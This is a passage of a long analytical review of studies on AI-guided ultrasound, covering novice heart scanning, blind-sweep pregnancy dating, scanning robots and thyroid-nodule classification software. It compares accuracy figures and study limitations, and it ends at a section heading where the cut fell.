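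Cardiologists can disagree about borderline cases even when the pictures are equally good, so the nurses' scanning probably does not explain all of these differences. But eight ventricles looked enlarged on the sonographer's scan and normal on the nurse's, while only one looked enlarged on the nurse's scan and normal on the sonographer's. This may be because a slice that misses the middle of a rounded chamber shows a smaller outline, so a slightly wrong plane could hide an enlargement in a picture that everyone considers adequate.

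The patient's build affected some assessments much more than others. The scans were adequate for judging the right ventricle in all 85 patients with a body mass index below 25, but in only 85% of those with an index of 30 or more. For the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart, the share fell from 98% to 70%. For the left ventricle, it hardly changed. Scans were least often adequate for the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, at 57.5% overall.

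The nurses' first ten scans were about as good as their last ten, which suggests that the software and the short training had brought them to a workable level before the study began.

### A rural cohort with poorer images

In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) tried Caption's software in two rural Australian towns with little sonographer support and four remote communities with none. Ten staff took part: six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none of whom had scanned a heart before. They had online lessons, a day of hands-on training and help by video on request. The 181 patients had symptoms or signs that might point to heart disease, but no diagnosis of heart failure or valve disease.

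A senior sonographer scored each image from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as diagnostic. A group of views was diagnostic if at least half of them reached that score. By this standard, 72% of patients had diagnostic parasternal images, 55% had diagnostic apical images, and only 81 patients (45%) had both.

Larger patients were harder to scan from the apical position. For each extra square metre of body surface, the odds of success there were multiplied by 0.16. Few people differ by that much, but an increase of 0.3 square metres, about one standard deviation in this group, would reduce a 55% chance of diagnostic apical images to about 41%. Patients with high blood pressure also had poorer images, even after the researchers adjusted for body size, and the reason is not obvious.

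The effects of profession and practice are unclear. Doctors' scans had almost four times the odds of being complete, and scans from an operator's eleventh onwards had almost three times the odds. However, the two doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, so the doctors and the practised operators were largely the same people. When Wright and colleagues used a model that gave each operator an individual level of performance, neither profession nor the number of scans had a clear effect, and both estimates reversed direction. Body size and blood pressure still mattered. The study therefore can't show whether practice helped or whether one or two people were good at scanning and kept doing it.

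### Comparing the hospital and rural results

The studies behind the 98.8% and 55% figures counted different things, so the gap between them does not show that the software stopped working outside the hospital. In the nurses' study, the cardiologists had ten views and needed only enough of them to answer the question. Wright and colleagues note that one parasternal view can be enough to estimate how well the left ventricle pumps. If 131 rural patients had good parasternal images, 99 had good apical ones and 81 had both, then 149 (82%) had at least one good set. That is still well below 98.8%, but much closer to it than 55% is.

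The stricter way of counting doesn't explain everything, because experts also scored individual pictures, from 1 to 5, in Baugh (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography*. Nine novices with eight hours of training scanned 159 patients using a handheld device with guidance, and 97.7% of their 954 pictures scored 3 or more. Average scores were slightly lower in heavier patients but stayed above 4.

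At the other end of the range, the 42 operators in a study by Mears and colleagues in a neurology intensive care unit had a ten-minute introduction and did a median of two scans each. Wright and colleagues include the study in their review of earlier work.

| Study | Operators and preparation | Patients | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 8 nurses; 1 hour of teaching, 9 practice scans | 240 at two US hospitals | Most of five cardiologists could answer the question from the examination | 98.8% for left ventricle, 92.5% for right ventricle size |
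| Baugh | 9 novices; 8 hours | 159 at several centres | A picture scored at least 3 out of 5 | 97.7% of pictures |
| Wright and colleagues | 10 rural staff; 1 day in person, plus online lessons | 181 in rural and remote Australia | At least half of the views in a group scored 3 or more | 72% parasternal, 55% apical |
| Mears and colleagues | 42 neurology staff; 10 minutes | 184 scans in intensive care | The view was interpretable | 51% for one parasternal view, 28% for one apical view |

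Body weight probably does not explain the rural result. About a third of the patients in the nurses' study were obese, compared with a quarter in rural Australia, although the nurses' study excluded people who could not lie flat or had a severe chest deformity. Apical views are also not always the harder ones for novices. In a study cited by Wright and colleagues, first-year medical students got diagnostic pictures in 86% of attempts at one apical view but only 58% at a parasternal one.

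Practice probably explains part of the gap. The eight rural operators who weren't doctors did 71 scans between them, about nine each. By the end of the study, the average rural nurse or health worker had scanned about as many patients as the hospital nurses had scanned for practice before their own study began. But the hospital nurses did well from their first study patients, so something else must have helped them too. Wright and colleagues suggest that hospital staff are more used to heart imaging and have sonographers nearby to ask.

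The rural patients may also have been harder to scan. No sonographer scanned the same people, so the study can't show how good the images could have been. It gives good reason to doubt that a clinic would get 98.8%, but it does not measure how much performance falls when the software is used outside a hospital.

### Testing the software against no software

None of these studies shows what guidance added, because no novice scanned without it. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 38 hospital doctors in training to use a handheld ultrasound device with or without guidance software from the company UltraSight. The doctors used the devices as they liked for two weeks, about five times each on average. The researchers then tested them on a different make of device, so the result reflects what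 the doctors had learned rather than how well they scanned while following instructions.

Those who had practised with guidance took a median of about 150 seconds to obtain five heart views, against about 265 seconds for the others. Their images had a median quality score of 15 out of 25, against 11, and they failed to get a view once, against eight times in the other group. The difference in speed is large, but the difference in quality is less convincing because the guided group had started at 13 and the control group at 11, and neither median moved by more than two points. Everyone was tested on the same healthy-looking volunteer, whose heart was easy to see, so the trial gives little evidence about patients who are hard to scan.

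In a test at an American emergency medicine programme, by contrast, AI improved image quality for experienced users but not for novices. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, asked 14 novices and 10 trainee doctors with more experience to find the apical four-chamber view in three volunteers, both with and without AI. The software labelled the heart's structures, graded the image and suggested movements. The novices had received only 20 minutes of teaching.

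Novices took a median of 136 seconds with the software and 75 without it, and their images were not clearly better. They found the correct imaging plane in 26% of attempts with the software and 17% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experienced users found it in 60% with the software and 37% without. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices lacked the hand skills to follow the software's advice.

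This is plausible, but the study is too small to settle it. The researchers tested three measures of quality in each of two groups, and one of the six comparisons was statistically significant, at p = 0.03. They didn't test whether the experienced users gained more than the novices. The data are also consistent with a modest benefit for novices that was too small to detect with 14 people.

The two results are compatible, because software can slow a beginner down at first and still teach them something over two weeks. So a hospital could reasonably lend guided devices to trainees for practice, but a clinic that gives one to an untrained nurse in an emergency may just get a longer examination.

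The same team found less benefit in the abdomen. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with the view between the liver and the right kidney, where doctors look for internal bleeding after an injury. With AI, novices took 85 seconds instead of 53 and experienced users took 44 instead of 28, and neither group's pictures improved. The experienced group had little room to improve because its pictures already showed all the essential structures in 93% of attempts. The software labelled organs and graded pictures but didn't suggest movements, so an operator who saw a low grade had to know which way to tilt the probe to raise it.

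The researchers think the grade encourages people to keep looking for a better picture, and an earlier trial they describe supports this. Thirty nurses, technicians and other staff new to ultrasound scanned the same area, and those who had automatic grading took longer but got better pictures, with a median score of 5 out of 5 compared with 4 for the rest. Another trial gave 60 US Army medics either automatic organ labels or no help. The labels made no difference to the time, and they improved the views of the left upper abdomen and pelvis but not the view beside the liver. The added time may therefore sometimes produce a better picture, and half a minute matters little in a routine examination, though it could matter when a patient is bleeding.

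### Lungs and other organs

There is less evidence for organs other than the heart. Huh and Park cite a multicentre validation study by Baloescu and colleagues as a sign that guidance is also feasible for the lungs. They also cite prospective tests in which novices obtained diagnostic-quality images of the urinary system, and in which experts rated novices' images of the abdominal aorta, part of the body's main artery, which doctors check for dangerous bulges.

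Most guidance studies, like the nurses' trial, are limited because they relied on experts to decide whether the images were adequate. This matters more for lungs than for the heart, because a good standard view of the heart normally contains the structure in question. Lung disease can be patchy, and a sharp clip of healthy tissue next to the diseased area would still count as adequate.

### From adequate pictures to a diagnosis

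Some newer heart studies do compare the final answer with a full examination. In *Smarter FoCUS*, Kane, Borgeson and colleagues tested guided scanning on 496 adults due to have a standard echocardiogram. The operators had no clinical or imaging experience, and Hodson (2026), in *Peer-Reviewed Study*, describes them as students. After a four-hour workshop, they took a median of four minutes to scan each patient. A second program estimated the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts reviewed only the 15.1% of scans that this program classified as abnormal or could not interpret.

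The views were adequate for the program in 95.0% of patients and for the experts in 97.4%. The whole procedure had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 95.4% for detecting a low ejection fraction. In a second group of 344 patients, the figures were 100% and 99.4%.

In the first group, the sensitivity seems to cover only patients with usable images. It matches finding 25 of 26 patients with an ejection fraction below 40%, but 28 of the 496 patients had one that low. The other percentages fit a total of about 483 patients, and the experts could read the images of 97.4% of the 496, which is the same number. If the two missing patients had unreadable scans and a clinic sent them home, the clinic would find 25 of 28, or 89%. If it referred them for a full examination, it would find 27, or 96%. With so few sick patients, a handful of failed scans can noticeably change the result.

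Mayo Clinic's *AI-assisted approach helps novice users capture heart ultrasound images, identify aortic stenosis* describes a larger study on detecting a narrowed aortic valve. Nine research staff with no clinical or ultrasound background had four hours of training and then scanned patients with guidance. Software could analyse nearly 97% of the examinations. It correctly identified 93% of patients with at least moderate narrowing and correctly ruled this out in 96% of those without it.

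*AI Guides Novices to Spot Aortic Stenosis* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the novices did 1,302 scans and that the software reached 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity on images from experienced sonographers. The sonographers' images apparently came from a separate group of patients, so the comparison is inexact. The study is still some of the best evidence that a diagnostic model can work nearly as well on images from guided novices as on images from professionals. However, the novices worked at Mayo Clinic sites, and the clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

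Only 49.4% of the patients whom the software flagged had a narrowed valve, mostly because the disease was uncommon. The percentages imply that about 4% of the people scanned had it. When experts checked the positive scans, the share rose to 91.1%, but they also dismissed some patients who did have the disease. A specialist's check therefore reduces false alarms at the risk of missing disease, and the specialist has only the novice's pictures to go by.

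Good images do not guarantee this level of accuracy. The review *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* describes a study in which intensive care staff with little ultrasound training obtained usable views in about 96% of 80 scans of 10 patients. In a separate part of the same study, the software's ejection fraction estimates identified only 56 to 70% of patients whose ejection fraction was 40% or lower.

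### When guidance replaces skill

Guidance comes closest to replacing an operator's skill when the question is broad and more than one view can answer it. A nurse who misses one view of the left ventricle usually has several others. But the nurses' protocol had only one dedicated view of the inferior vena cava, and they often failed to show it well enough. Doppler, which measures blood flow and is important for grading valve disease, is even harder for novices because the beam has to line up with the flow. Wright and colleagues note that current guidance systems don't help with it.

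The operator also seems to need some hours of training and enough patients to stay in practice. The best results followed training that lasted from a few hours to a day or included several supervised scans, and the poorest followed 10 or 20 minutes of training. These studies always differed in other ways too, so it is hard to name a minimum. Lenning and colleagues recommend at least an hour. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which one novice's performance levelled off only after 40 to 60 scans, and propose that each rural site rely on a few "super users". Those users would get enough practice, but the service would suffer whenever one of them left.

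Skill still matters most when the picture stays poor. If the images have been below the quality mark for two minutes, a sonographer can try another gap between the ribs, move the patient, or decide that the patient needs a different test, while a novice can accept the best clip so far or keep searching. Obesity, chronic lung disease and mechanical ventilation make poor pictures more likely, according to the review of handheld heart scanning, and they are common in patients who need their hearts checked.

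A limited scan may still be better than none. In Mears and colleagues' intensive care study, 37% of the scans changed the patient's treatment, even though about half or more of the attempts at some views failed. A change in treatment doesn't show that the patient benefited, however. Wright and colleagues consider guided scanning suitable for occasional use when no sonographer is available. They would use normal results to rule out disease and follow abnormal ones with a full examination. This approach depends on the normal results being right. Eight enlarged ventricles looked normal on the nurses' scans, which is a reason to check normal results directly by giving a full examination to some of the patients whom a guided scan has cleared.

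Guidance is meant for scans in which the operator must find a particular view. For some questions, it may be easier to have the operator follow a fixed sweep instead, as in a screening method for rheumatic heart disease that Wright and colleagues mention.

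## Pregnancy ultrasound from fixed sweeps

In a fixed sweep, also called a blind sweep, the operator moves the ultrasound probe along a set path without searching for any particular anatomy. Software that coaches the operator toward a view still requires that search. Fixed sweeps have had their best results so far in dating a pregnancy, or estimating how many weeks old it is. In studies in the United States, Zambia and Kenya, fixed sweeps by people new to ultrasound dated pregnancies about as accurately as standard measurements. The evidence for this approach is stronger than for any other attempt to remove the need for skill in image capture.

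Midwives and doctors need to know how far along a pregnancy is to tell whether a baby is too small or labour is starting too early. The World Health Organization recommends at least one scan before 24 weeks, but many poorer countries lack trained staff and suitable machines, as Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-time gestational-age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*.

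### From calipers to sweeps

Until almost 14 weeks, sonographers date a pregnancy by the crown–rump length, the distance from the top of the fetus's head to its buttocks. The sonographer moves the probe until the screen shows a lengthwise slice of the whole body, freezes the picture and places a digital caliper at each end. The machine converts the length into a gestational age. Later, sonographers measure the head, abdomen and thighbone instead. *Development of a Machine Learning Model for Sonographic Assessment of Gestational Age* (2023) describes this work as time-consuming and operator dependent. Each measurement has its own standard plane, a slice that the sonographer recognizes by the landmarks in it. Tilting the probe slightly can make the thighbone look too short.

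The usual fixed-sweep protocol consists of six strokes of the probe, some along the belly and others across it. DeStigter and colleagues introduced the protocol in 2011 so that non-experts could record video for a distant expert to read, according to *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (Bhandari, Poudel and colleagues, 2026). Any health worker can learn it within two hours, according to *Automated interpretation of prenatal ultrasound using a predefined acquisition protocol* (van den Heuvel and colleagues, 2019).

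Van den Heuvel's team replaced the distant expert with software. Health workers in Wolisso, Ethiopia, recorded the sweeps, and neural networks found the fetal head in the video and estimated its circumference, as a sonographer would, but from worse images. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* reports that the resulting gestational age fell within the expected range for most women.

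Newer models estimate gestational age without the measurement. Developers train them on sweeps from pregnancies whose age is known, usually from an early scan, and adjust the network until its estimates are close to those ages. Nobody has to mark the head or pick out the frame that shows it best, and the model can use anything in the video that changes with age.

### Trials in North Carolina, Zambia, Chicago and Nairobi

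The first large collection of sweeps came from the Fetal Age Machine Learning Initiative, a project in North Carolina and Zambia. Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2022) used it to train a model that estimated gestational age with smaller errors than standard measurements did. Sonographers recorded the sweeps in the main test set, but the model's performance appeared to extend to another set that untrained users in Zambia recorded with low-cost devices. Bhandari and colleagues build on this work.

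*A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues, 2022) describes a second model. On 406 sonographer scans, its error in estimating gestational age averaged 1.4 days less than that of standard measurement. The team also tested it on sweeps by Zambian novices with eight hours of training. The novices scanned 114 women, according to the preprint, *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings* (2022). The model was still about as accurate as standard measurement or better, even with only two of the six types of sweep.

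Stringer and colleagues (2024) then ran a prospective study in which novices used a cheap battery-powered probe with the software built in. The novices had one day of training, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging*, and were compared with sonographers using high-end machines. The study enrolled 400 women with confirmed due dates, according to UNC School of Medicine's *FAMLI publications*. Google's study by Willis and colleagues (2026), described in AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, tested the method in new clinics in Chicago and Nairobi.

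| Study | Who held the probe for the AI | Pregnancies | AI's mean error | Standard method's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokaprakarn and colleagues | Sonographers (main test set) | 4,695 women recruited in North Carolina and Zambia, for training and testing | 3.9 days | 4.7 days |
| Stringer and colleagues | Novices, one day of training | 400 women in North Carolina and Zambia; main result at 14 to 27 weeks | 3.2 days | 3.0 days |
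| Willis and colleagues | Five novices | 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi, at 16 to 36 weeks | 4.2 days | 4.5 days |

The errors are averages that ignore direction, so an estimate three days early and one three days late both count as three days. The fair comparison is between the two figures in the same row. Errors in different rows are hard to compare because babies of the same age differ more in size as pregnancy goes on, and the Google study included women as late as 36 weeks.

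Before rounding, the model's error in the Google study was 4.18 days across both cities, compared with 4.48 days for standard clinical assessment. GadgetBond's *Google AI ultrasound matches expert sonographer accuracy in study* (2026) shows these figures side by side, and they could easily be mistaken for the results in the two cities. By city, the model's error was 4.1 days in Chicago, among 192 women, and 4.3 days in Nairobi, among 193. The researchers had decided beforehand that the model would pass if its error was less than one day larger than that of standard assessment.

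Five people who had never used ultrasound did the sweeps, two in Chicago and three in Nairobi. The Chicago operators received a handout, spoken instructions and a brief demonstration. The researchers then revised the training and gave the Nairobi operators six hours of hands-on practice. The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago but only 1.8% in Nairobi. The longer training may well explain the difference, but the two sites also had different operators and scanned different women, and five operators are too few to separate these effects.

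The Nairobi result is more informative than the Chicago one because the model had not been adapted to Nairobi. Google built the model from the North Carolina and Zambia data, then adapted it with scans from 120 other women in Chicago. The model's error was only about a fifth of a day higher in Nairobi than in Chicago.

AuntMinnie reports the share of sweeps rejected but not the number of women left without an estimate, which may be very small. With six sweeps per woman, a 7.9% rejection rate and independent failures, 39% of women would lose at least one sweep, but only about one in 60,000 would have fewer than two left. The true number is probably higher, because failures cluster in women who are hard to scan. Still, this system can tolerate some rejected sweeps, whereas the eye-screening system in the Stanford clinics needed all four photographs to be good and gave no result for more than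 a third of visits.

### Why a poor sweep does limited damage

A caliper measurement uses one frame, but a set of six sweeps has hundreds, and nearly all those that show the fetus contain some information about its age. In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, Benson, Walton and colleagues trained a model on more than two million images from 78,531 pregnancies to estimate the age of a fetus from any image of it, whatever the angle. The model's mean error on single images was 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks and 2.8 days at 18 to 24 weeks, lower than that of standard measurement.

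Their model also gives an uncertainty value for each image, based on its quality. Values of this kind make it possible to combine frames sensibly. If frame i suggests an age gᵢ with a typical error σᵢ, a standard way to average them is

age = Σ(gᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

A frame with three times the uncertainty of the others gets a ninth of their weight, so a stretch of video with poor probe contact hardly affects the answer, as long as the model assigns high uncertainty to those frames.

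Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one reading to the next. For n equally good readings, the variance of the average is s² + e²/n, where s is the typical size of the error the readings share and e is the typical size of the error that changes each time. If the fetus is large for its age, or the software has the wrong scale for the picture, every frame makes the fetus look too old, and averaging more frames won't correct the error.

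Eisenkolb and colleagues estimated both kinds of error, using repeated scans instead of single frames. At a London hospital, 32 experienced sonographers used an AI system from GE HealthCare to scan 285 women twice each at 11 to 13 weeks. They swept over the fetus without following a set path or choosing views, until a ring on the screen showed that the software had enough data. The first scan took a median of 23 seconds. The system gave a gestational age in every case.

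The error that changed between two scans by the same sonographer had a standard deviation of 1.4 days. The disagreement with crown–rump length that persisted for a given woman was slightly larger, at 1.6 days. By these figures, the mean error is 1.8 days for one scan and 1.6 for the average of two, and it would still be about 1.3 days after any number of repeats. (This leaves out a constant bias of about 1.3 days, which recalibration could remove.)

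Differences between sonographers added little variation, with a standard deviation of 0.24 days. This is about the closest thing in this literature to a direct measurement of operator dependence. The result is encouraging, but all the sonographers were certified professionals. When they used calipers, their mean error was about 0.8 days, so a hospital that has certified sonographers would lose precision by switching to the AI.

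Sweeps, like frames, can be redundant. *Determining Fetal Orientations From Blind Sweep Ultrasound Video* (2025) describes a system that finds which way the fetus is lying from five vertical sweeps. In most of the successful cases, one sweep down the midline was enough, so the paper proposes starting with that one.

The meta-analysis *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation* found a pooled error of 2.55 days for models that read sweep videos and 4.32 days for models that read still images. The two groups of studies covered different women at different stages of pregnancy, so this difference doesn't prove that sweeps are better. It does suggest that gestational age can be estimated without the standard plane with little loss of accuracy.

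### Questions that need one exact view

A small hole between two chambers of the fetal heart may be visible in only a few frames taken from the right angle. Hundreds of frames that miss it are not evidence that it is absent, and averaging them with the few that show it would hide the finding.

Usable frames can be rare in ultrasound sweeps, as infant hip scans show. Doctors look for poorly formed hip joints by measuring angles on one particular slice. In *Explainable Quality Assessment and Measurement from Real-World Hip Ultrasound Cine Sweeps*, experts reviewed more than 32,000 frames from sweeps of 109 hips at a community clinic and marked 107 frames as suitable for measurement, or about one per hip. A model that misses the suitable frame may have no other to measure.

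Estimating birth weight from fixed sweeps is harder than dating a pregnancy but easier than detecting heart defects. The usual formulas need measurements from standard planes, which a fixed sweep crosses only briefly. *Foundation Model-driven Key Anatomy Frame Selection for Blind-sweep Ultrasound Fetal Birth Weight* (2026) tested a general ultrasound model trained on large numbers of standard planes. On sweep video, it estimated birth weight less accurately than a formula using senior sonographers' measurements. The paper's own method first selects the frames that show key anatomy. *Structure-Augmented Standard Plane Detection with Temporal Aggregation in Blind-Sweep Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) addresses the same search problem using 300 sets of sweeps. In both papers, software does the sonographer's task of finding the right view, but only after the scan, when nobody can adjust the probe to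 get a better one.

For heart defects, researchers have mostly worked with video of the heart itself, which requires an operator who can find it. *AI-Driven Three-Dimensional Reconstruction of Fetal Cardiovascular Pathways from Ultrasound Sweep Videos* describes software that turns such a video into a 3D model of the heart and its vessels. Twelve obstetricians judged 20 videos, six of them from fetuses with heart defects, first without the 3D model and then with it. The test is weak because six abnormal hearts cannot represent the many kinds of defect, and because the second reading could start five minutes after the first, so any improvement might come from seeing the same videos again.

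Sonio Suspect, commercial software for detecting fetal abnormalities that the US regulator has cleared, also starts by identifying which standard view an image shows. It then looks for the structures that belong in that view, according to *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. It can flag an image because an expected structure is not visible. That makes sense when a sonographer has captured the view properly, but if the probe was badly placed, a structure that is present in the fetus may not appear in the image.

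### What the operator still has to do

The person doing a fixed sweep still has to keep the probe in contact with the skin, press evenly, follow the path and hold the probe the right way round. Bhandari and colleagues studied the effects of some operator errors, using sweeps from North Carolina and Zambia. They altered half of their test sweeps by computer, reversing some, mirroring others as if the operator had turned the probe round, and removing the beginning or end of others.

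They then had models judge whether the fetus was head-down and whether the placenta lay at the front or the back of the womb. With the altered sweeps, the model for the fetus's position was right in 66% of single sweeps and, when all six sweeps were combined, in 75% of patients. To mimic repeating the bad sweeps, the researchers replaced every sweep that software flagged with the original, which raised accuracy to 84% for single sweeps and 85% for patients. For the placenta, accuracy per patient rose from 89.5% to 93%.

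The checking software recognized reversed and mirrored sweeps with at least 97% accuracy, and incomplete ones with 89%. The study did not test pregnancy dating, which these mistakes probably harm less because a head is the same size whichever way the probe moves over it. But the mistakes were artificial, and the replacement was always a perfect sweep. The study also left out lost contact and shadows, the faults one would most expect from a beginner.

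Bhandari and colleagues' software partly accounts for differences in speed by keeping 32 evenly spaced frames from each sweep, so slow and fast sweeps produce similar sets of images if the speed is steady. If the operator stops halfway, many of those frames show the same spot.

Some women are also harder to scan. In Stringer and colleagues' study, the AI's and the sonographers' errors differed by 0.2 days overall, but by 0.7 days in women with a body mass index of 30 or more (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2024). The study excluded women with an index of 40 or more, who are probably the hardest to scan.

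JournalFeed points out that the same study admitted only women with a single, living fetus and no known abnormality. Sonographers had already scanned the women early in pregnancy and checked for twins before the novices scanned them. A rural clinic that uses the method because it has no sonographer can't do that check first. Developers are working on this, and a Gates Foundation (2025) list of fixed-sweep software includes models for twins, the amount of fluid around the fetus and the position of the placenta. Each model checks for something its developers chose in advance, whereas a sonographer looking for the head may also notice a problem she wasn't looking for.

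The operator's judgement can fill part of this gap. The Gates Foundation's *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya* (2026) describes how Christine Watima, a nurse in western Kenya, suspected that a patient was carrying twins before a handheld ultrasound confirmed it. The scan also showed something else that changed the birth plan. Two hours of training in moving a probe would not teach anyone to suspect twins, so it matters whether the novice is a midwife or someone hired only to scan.

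Two projects should show how well the method works with ordinary staff. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* is a protocol for midwives at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa to date the pregnancies of 969 women, with a sonographer's measurements as the reference. In *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*, Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues (2026) describe how they will evaluate a pilot of AI pregnancy dating in Zambia.

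### Robots

A robot arm can take over both finding the right view and moving the probe. Schueler and colleagues review robots that scan the carotid artery in the neck. UltraBot learned each view by copying experts' movements, so it also reproduces their habits. UltraHiT continually checks whether the scan is following the usual anatomy or needs one of twelve corrective movements. Both have an advantage over software that guides a person, because the arm's sensors measure the probe's exact position. Schueler and colleagues give no success rates for either robot, and in the live test of their own system a person held the probe.

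Unlike a fixed sweep, these robots look for particular views, so in principle they could help with questions that need one exact slice. But a fetus moves more than a neck does. Cost and upkeep also count against robots in the places that most need pregnancy dating. Willis and colleagues' method needs only a handheld probe, yet they list unreliable power and the need for tougher hardware among its obstacles, according to AuntMinnie.

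## Thyroid and breast ultrasound: classifying a still frame the operator chose

Most commercial software for thyroid or breast lumps works from still frames the operator picks, rather than from the hundreds of frames a fixed sweep provides.

The thyroid is a gland at the front of the neck. Lumps in it, or nodules, are common and mostly harmless, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which ones to sample with a fine needle. The operator finds the nodule, measures it and freezes a representative slice. With S-Detect, a program built into some Samsung ultrasound machines, the operator then marks the area around the nodule and accepts or corrects the outline the software draws. The classifier runs only after these steps. It describes the nodule's features and labels it "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". The breast version works much the same way.

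### How pressure, gain and plane change the score

Doctors rate a thyroid nodule's risk with a points system. In the American system, explained in *The 2017 ACR TI-RADS*, a nodule gets three points if it is taller than wide, meaning it measures more from front to back than from side to side on a horizontal slice through the neck. Few benign nodules have this shape. But the probe also presses on the neck from front to back, so the operator's pressure can change the shape that is measured.

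A hypothetical nodule is 12 mm long, 9 mm from front to back and 8.5 mm wide. It scores two points for being solid, two for being darker than the tissue around it and three for being taller than wide. The total of seven puts it in the highest risk category, for which the system recommends a biopsy from 10 mm upwards. If the operator presses hard enough to reduce the front-to-back measurement to 8 mm, the nodule is no longer taller than wide and scores only four points. For a nodule of this length, the system then recommends repeat scans over five years. The radiologists in *Chinese thyroid imaging reporting and data system with redefined marked hypoechogenicity* kept their pressure to a minimum to avoid this kind of distortion.

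Gain has a similar effect on margins. An irregular edge adds two points and an edge that is hard to make out adds none, so a setting that blurs an irregular edge can lower the score. No single setting is correct, because good operators adapt it to the patient. The operators in *Ultrasound radiomics for preoperative evaluation of Ki-67 proliferation index* adjusted gain, depth and focus each time to show the nodule's features clearly. Two competent operators may therefore give the software images that show the same nodule's edge differently.

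The choice of plane matters even when one skilled person does all the scanning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *S-Thyroid Computer-Aided Diagnosis Ultrasound System of Thyroid Nodules*, ran a thyroid program on a crosswise and a lengthwise slice of 149 nodules. Agreement between the two results, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.34 for shape and 0.40 for the risk category. One small cancer was taller than wide with suspicious bright spots in the crosswise slice, but wider than tall with no spots in the lengthwise one.

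Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a lengthwise slice shows the nodule's length instead of its width. The program's separate risk score, which runs from 0 to 1, agreed much better between planes, but the cut-off that best separated cancers from benign nodules was 0.5 in the crosswise plane and 0.94 in the lengthwise one. A score of 0.7 would therefore count as malignant in the crosswise plane and benign in the lengthwise one. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided diagnosis system* also found different risk scores in the two planes, and advises against using the lengthwise view alone.

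### Twenty operators and the same five nodules

In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 people scanned the same five patients at a Copenhagen hospital. Each patient had one nodule, and one of the five nodules was cancerous. The operators were eight final-year medical students with two hours of thyroid training, three first-year trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, and nine senior trainees who had each done at least 100 neck scans. They had ten minutes per patient to scan the thyroid, rate the nodule, freeze the best frame, run S-Detect and rate the nodule again. Two experts scored their scanning skill.

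| Operators | Scanning skill (1 to 5) | AI's diagnosis correct | Biopsy advice correct before AI | Biopsy advice correct after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 students | 2.6 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 67.1% |
| 3 first-year trainees | 2.7 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| 9 senior trainees | 4.3 | 72.2% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| All 20 | | 71.3% | 69.8% | 69.3% |

The AI did not improve the operators' advice. It led them to change their minds in 11 cases, four times for the better and seven for the worse. Students made seven of the 11 changes, and senior trainees made one.

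Edström and colleagues checked the AI's diagnoses against laboratory results and the biopsy advice against three experts, so these figures can't show whether the AI was better than the operators. Neither result is impressive for these patients. Calling every nodule benign would have matched the laboratory 80% of the time. Recommending a biopsy every time would have matched the experts equally often, because they would have sampled four of the five nodules.

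The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The patients and machines were the same for everyone, so the choice of frame probably explains most of the difference. But the range doesn't show that some operators were better than others at capturing images for the AI. S-Detect was right in 15% of scans of the cancer, 55% and 90% of scans of two benign nodules, and every scan of the other two. If all 20 operators had these same chances of a correct result on each nodule, both extremes would still appear in about four trials out of ten. Skill can't be separated from luck here because each operator froze only one frame per nodule.

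Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *The human variable*, a commentary on the trial, that accuracy depends on the model and the operator together. They expect AI to do little for consistency until operators scan in a standard way. The trial gives them some support, since two operators picked at random would have received different diagnoses for the same nodule about one time in five.

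Athreya and colleagues also write that novices limited the AI's help by giving it poorer images, but the data don't support this. The AI did slightly better with the students' images than with the senior trainees', although the students were much less skilled at scanning. It did worse with the first-year trainees' images, but there were only three of those trainees. Elsewhere in the commentary, they write that poor acquisition does not selectively disadvantage novices, which fits the results better. They also accept that five nodules are too few for firm conclusions.

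In *The current landscape of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Nigam and Shaha (2026) put more weight on the algorithm's limits. The cancer supports their view. It was oval and smooth, with no calcium deposits, and the experts apparently rated it high-risk because it was much darker than the surrounding tissue. S-Detect's description of a nodule doesn't distinguish markedly dark from mildly dark. If its diagnosis doesn't account for the difference either, a better frame might not have helped much.

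### The same lesion in another frame

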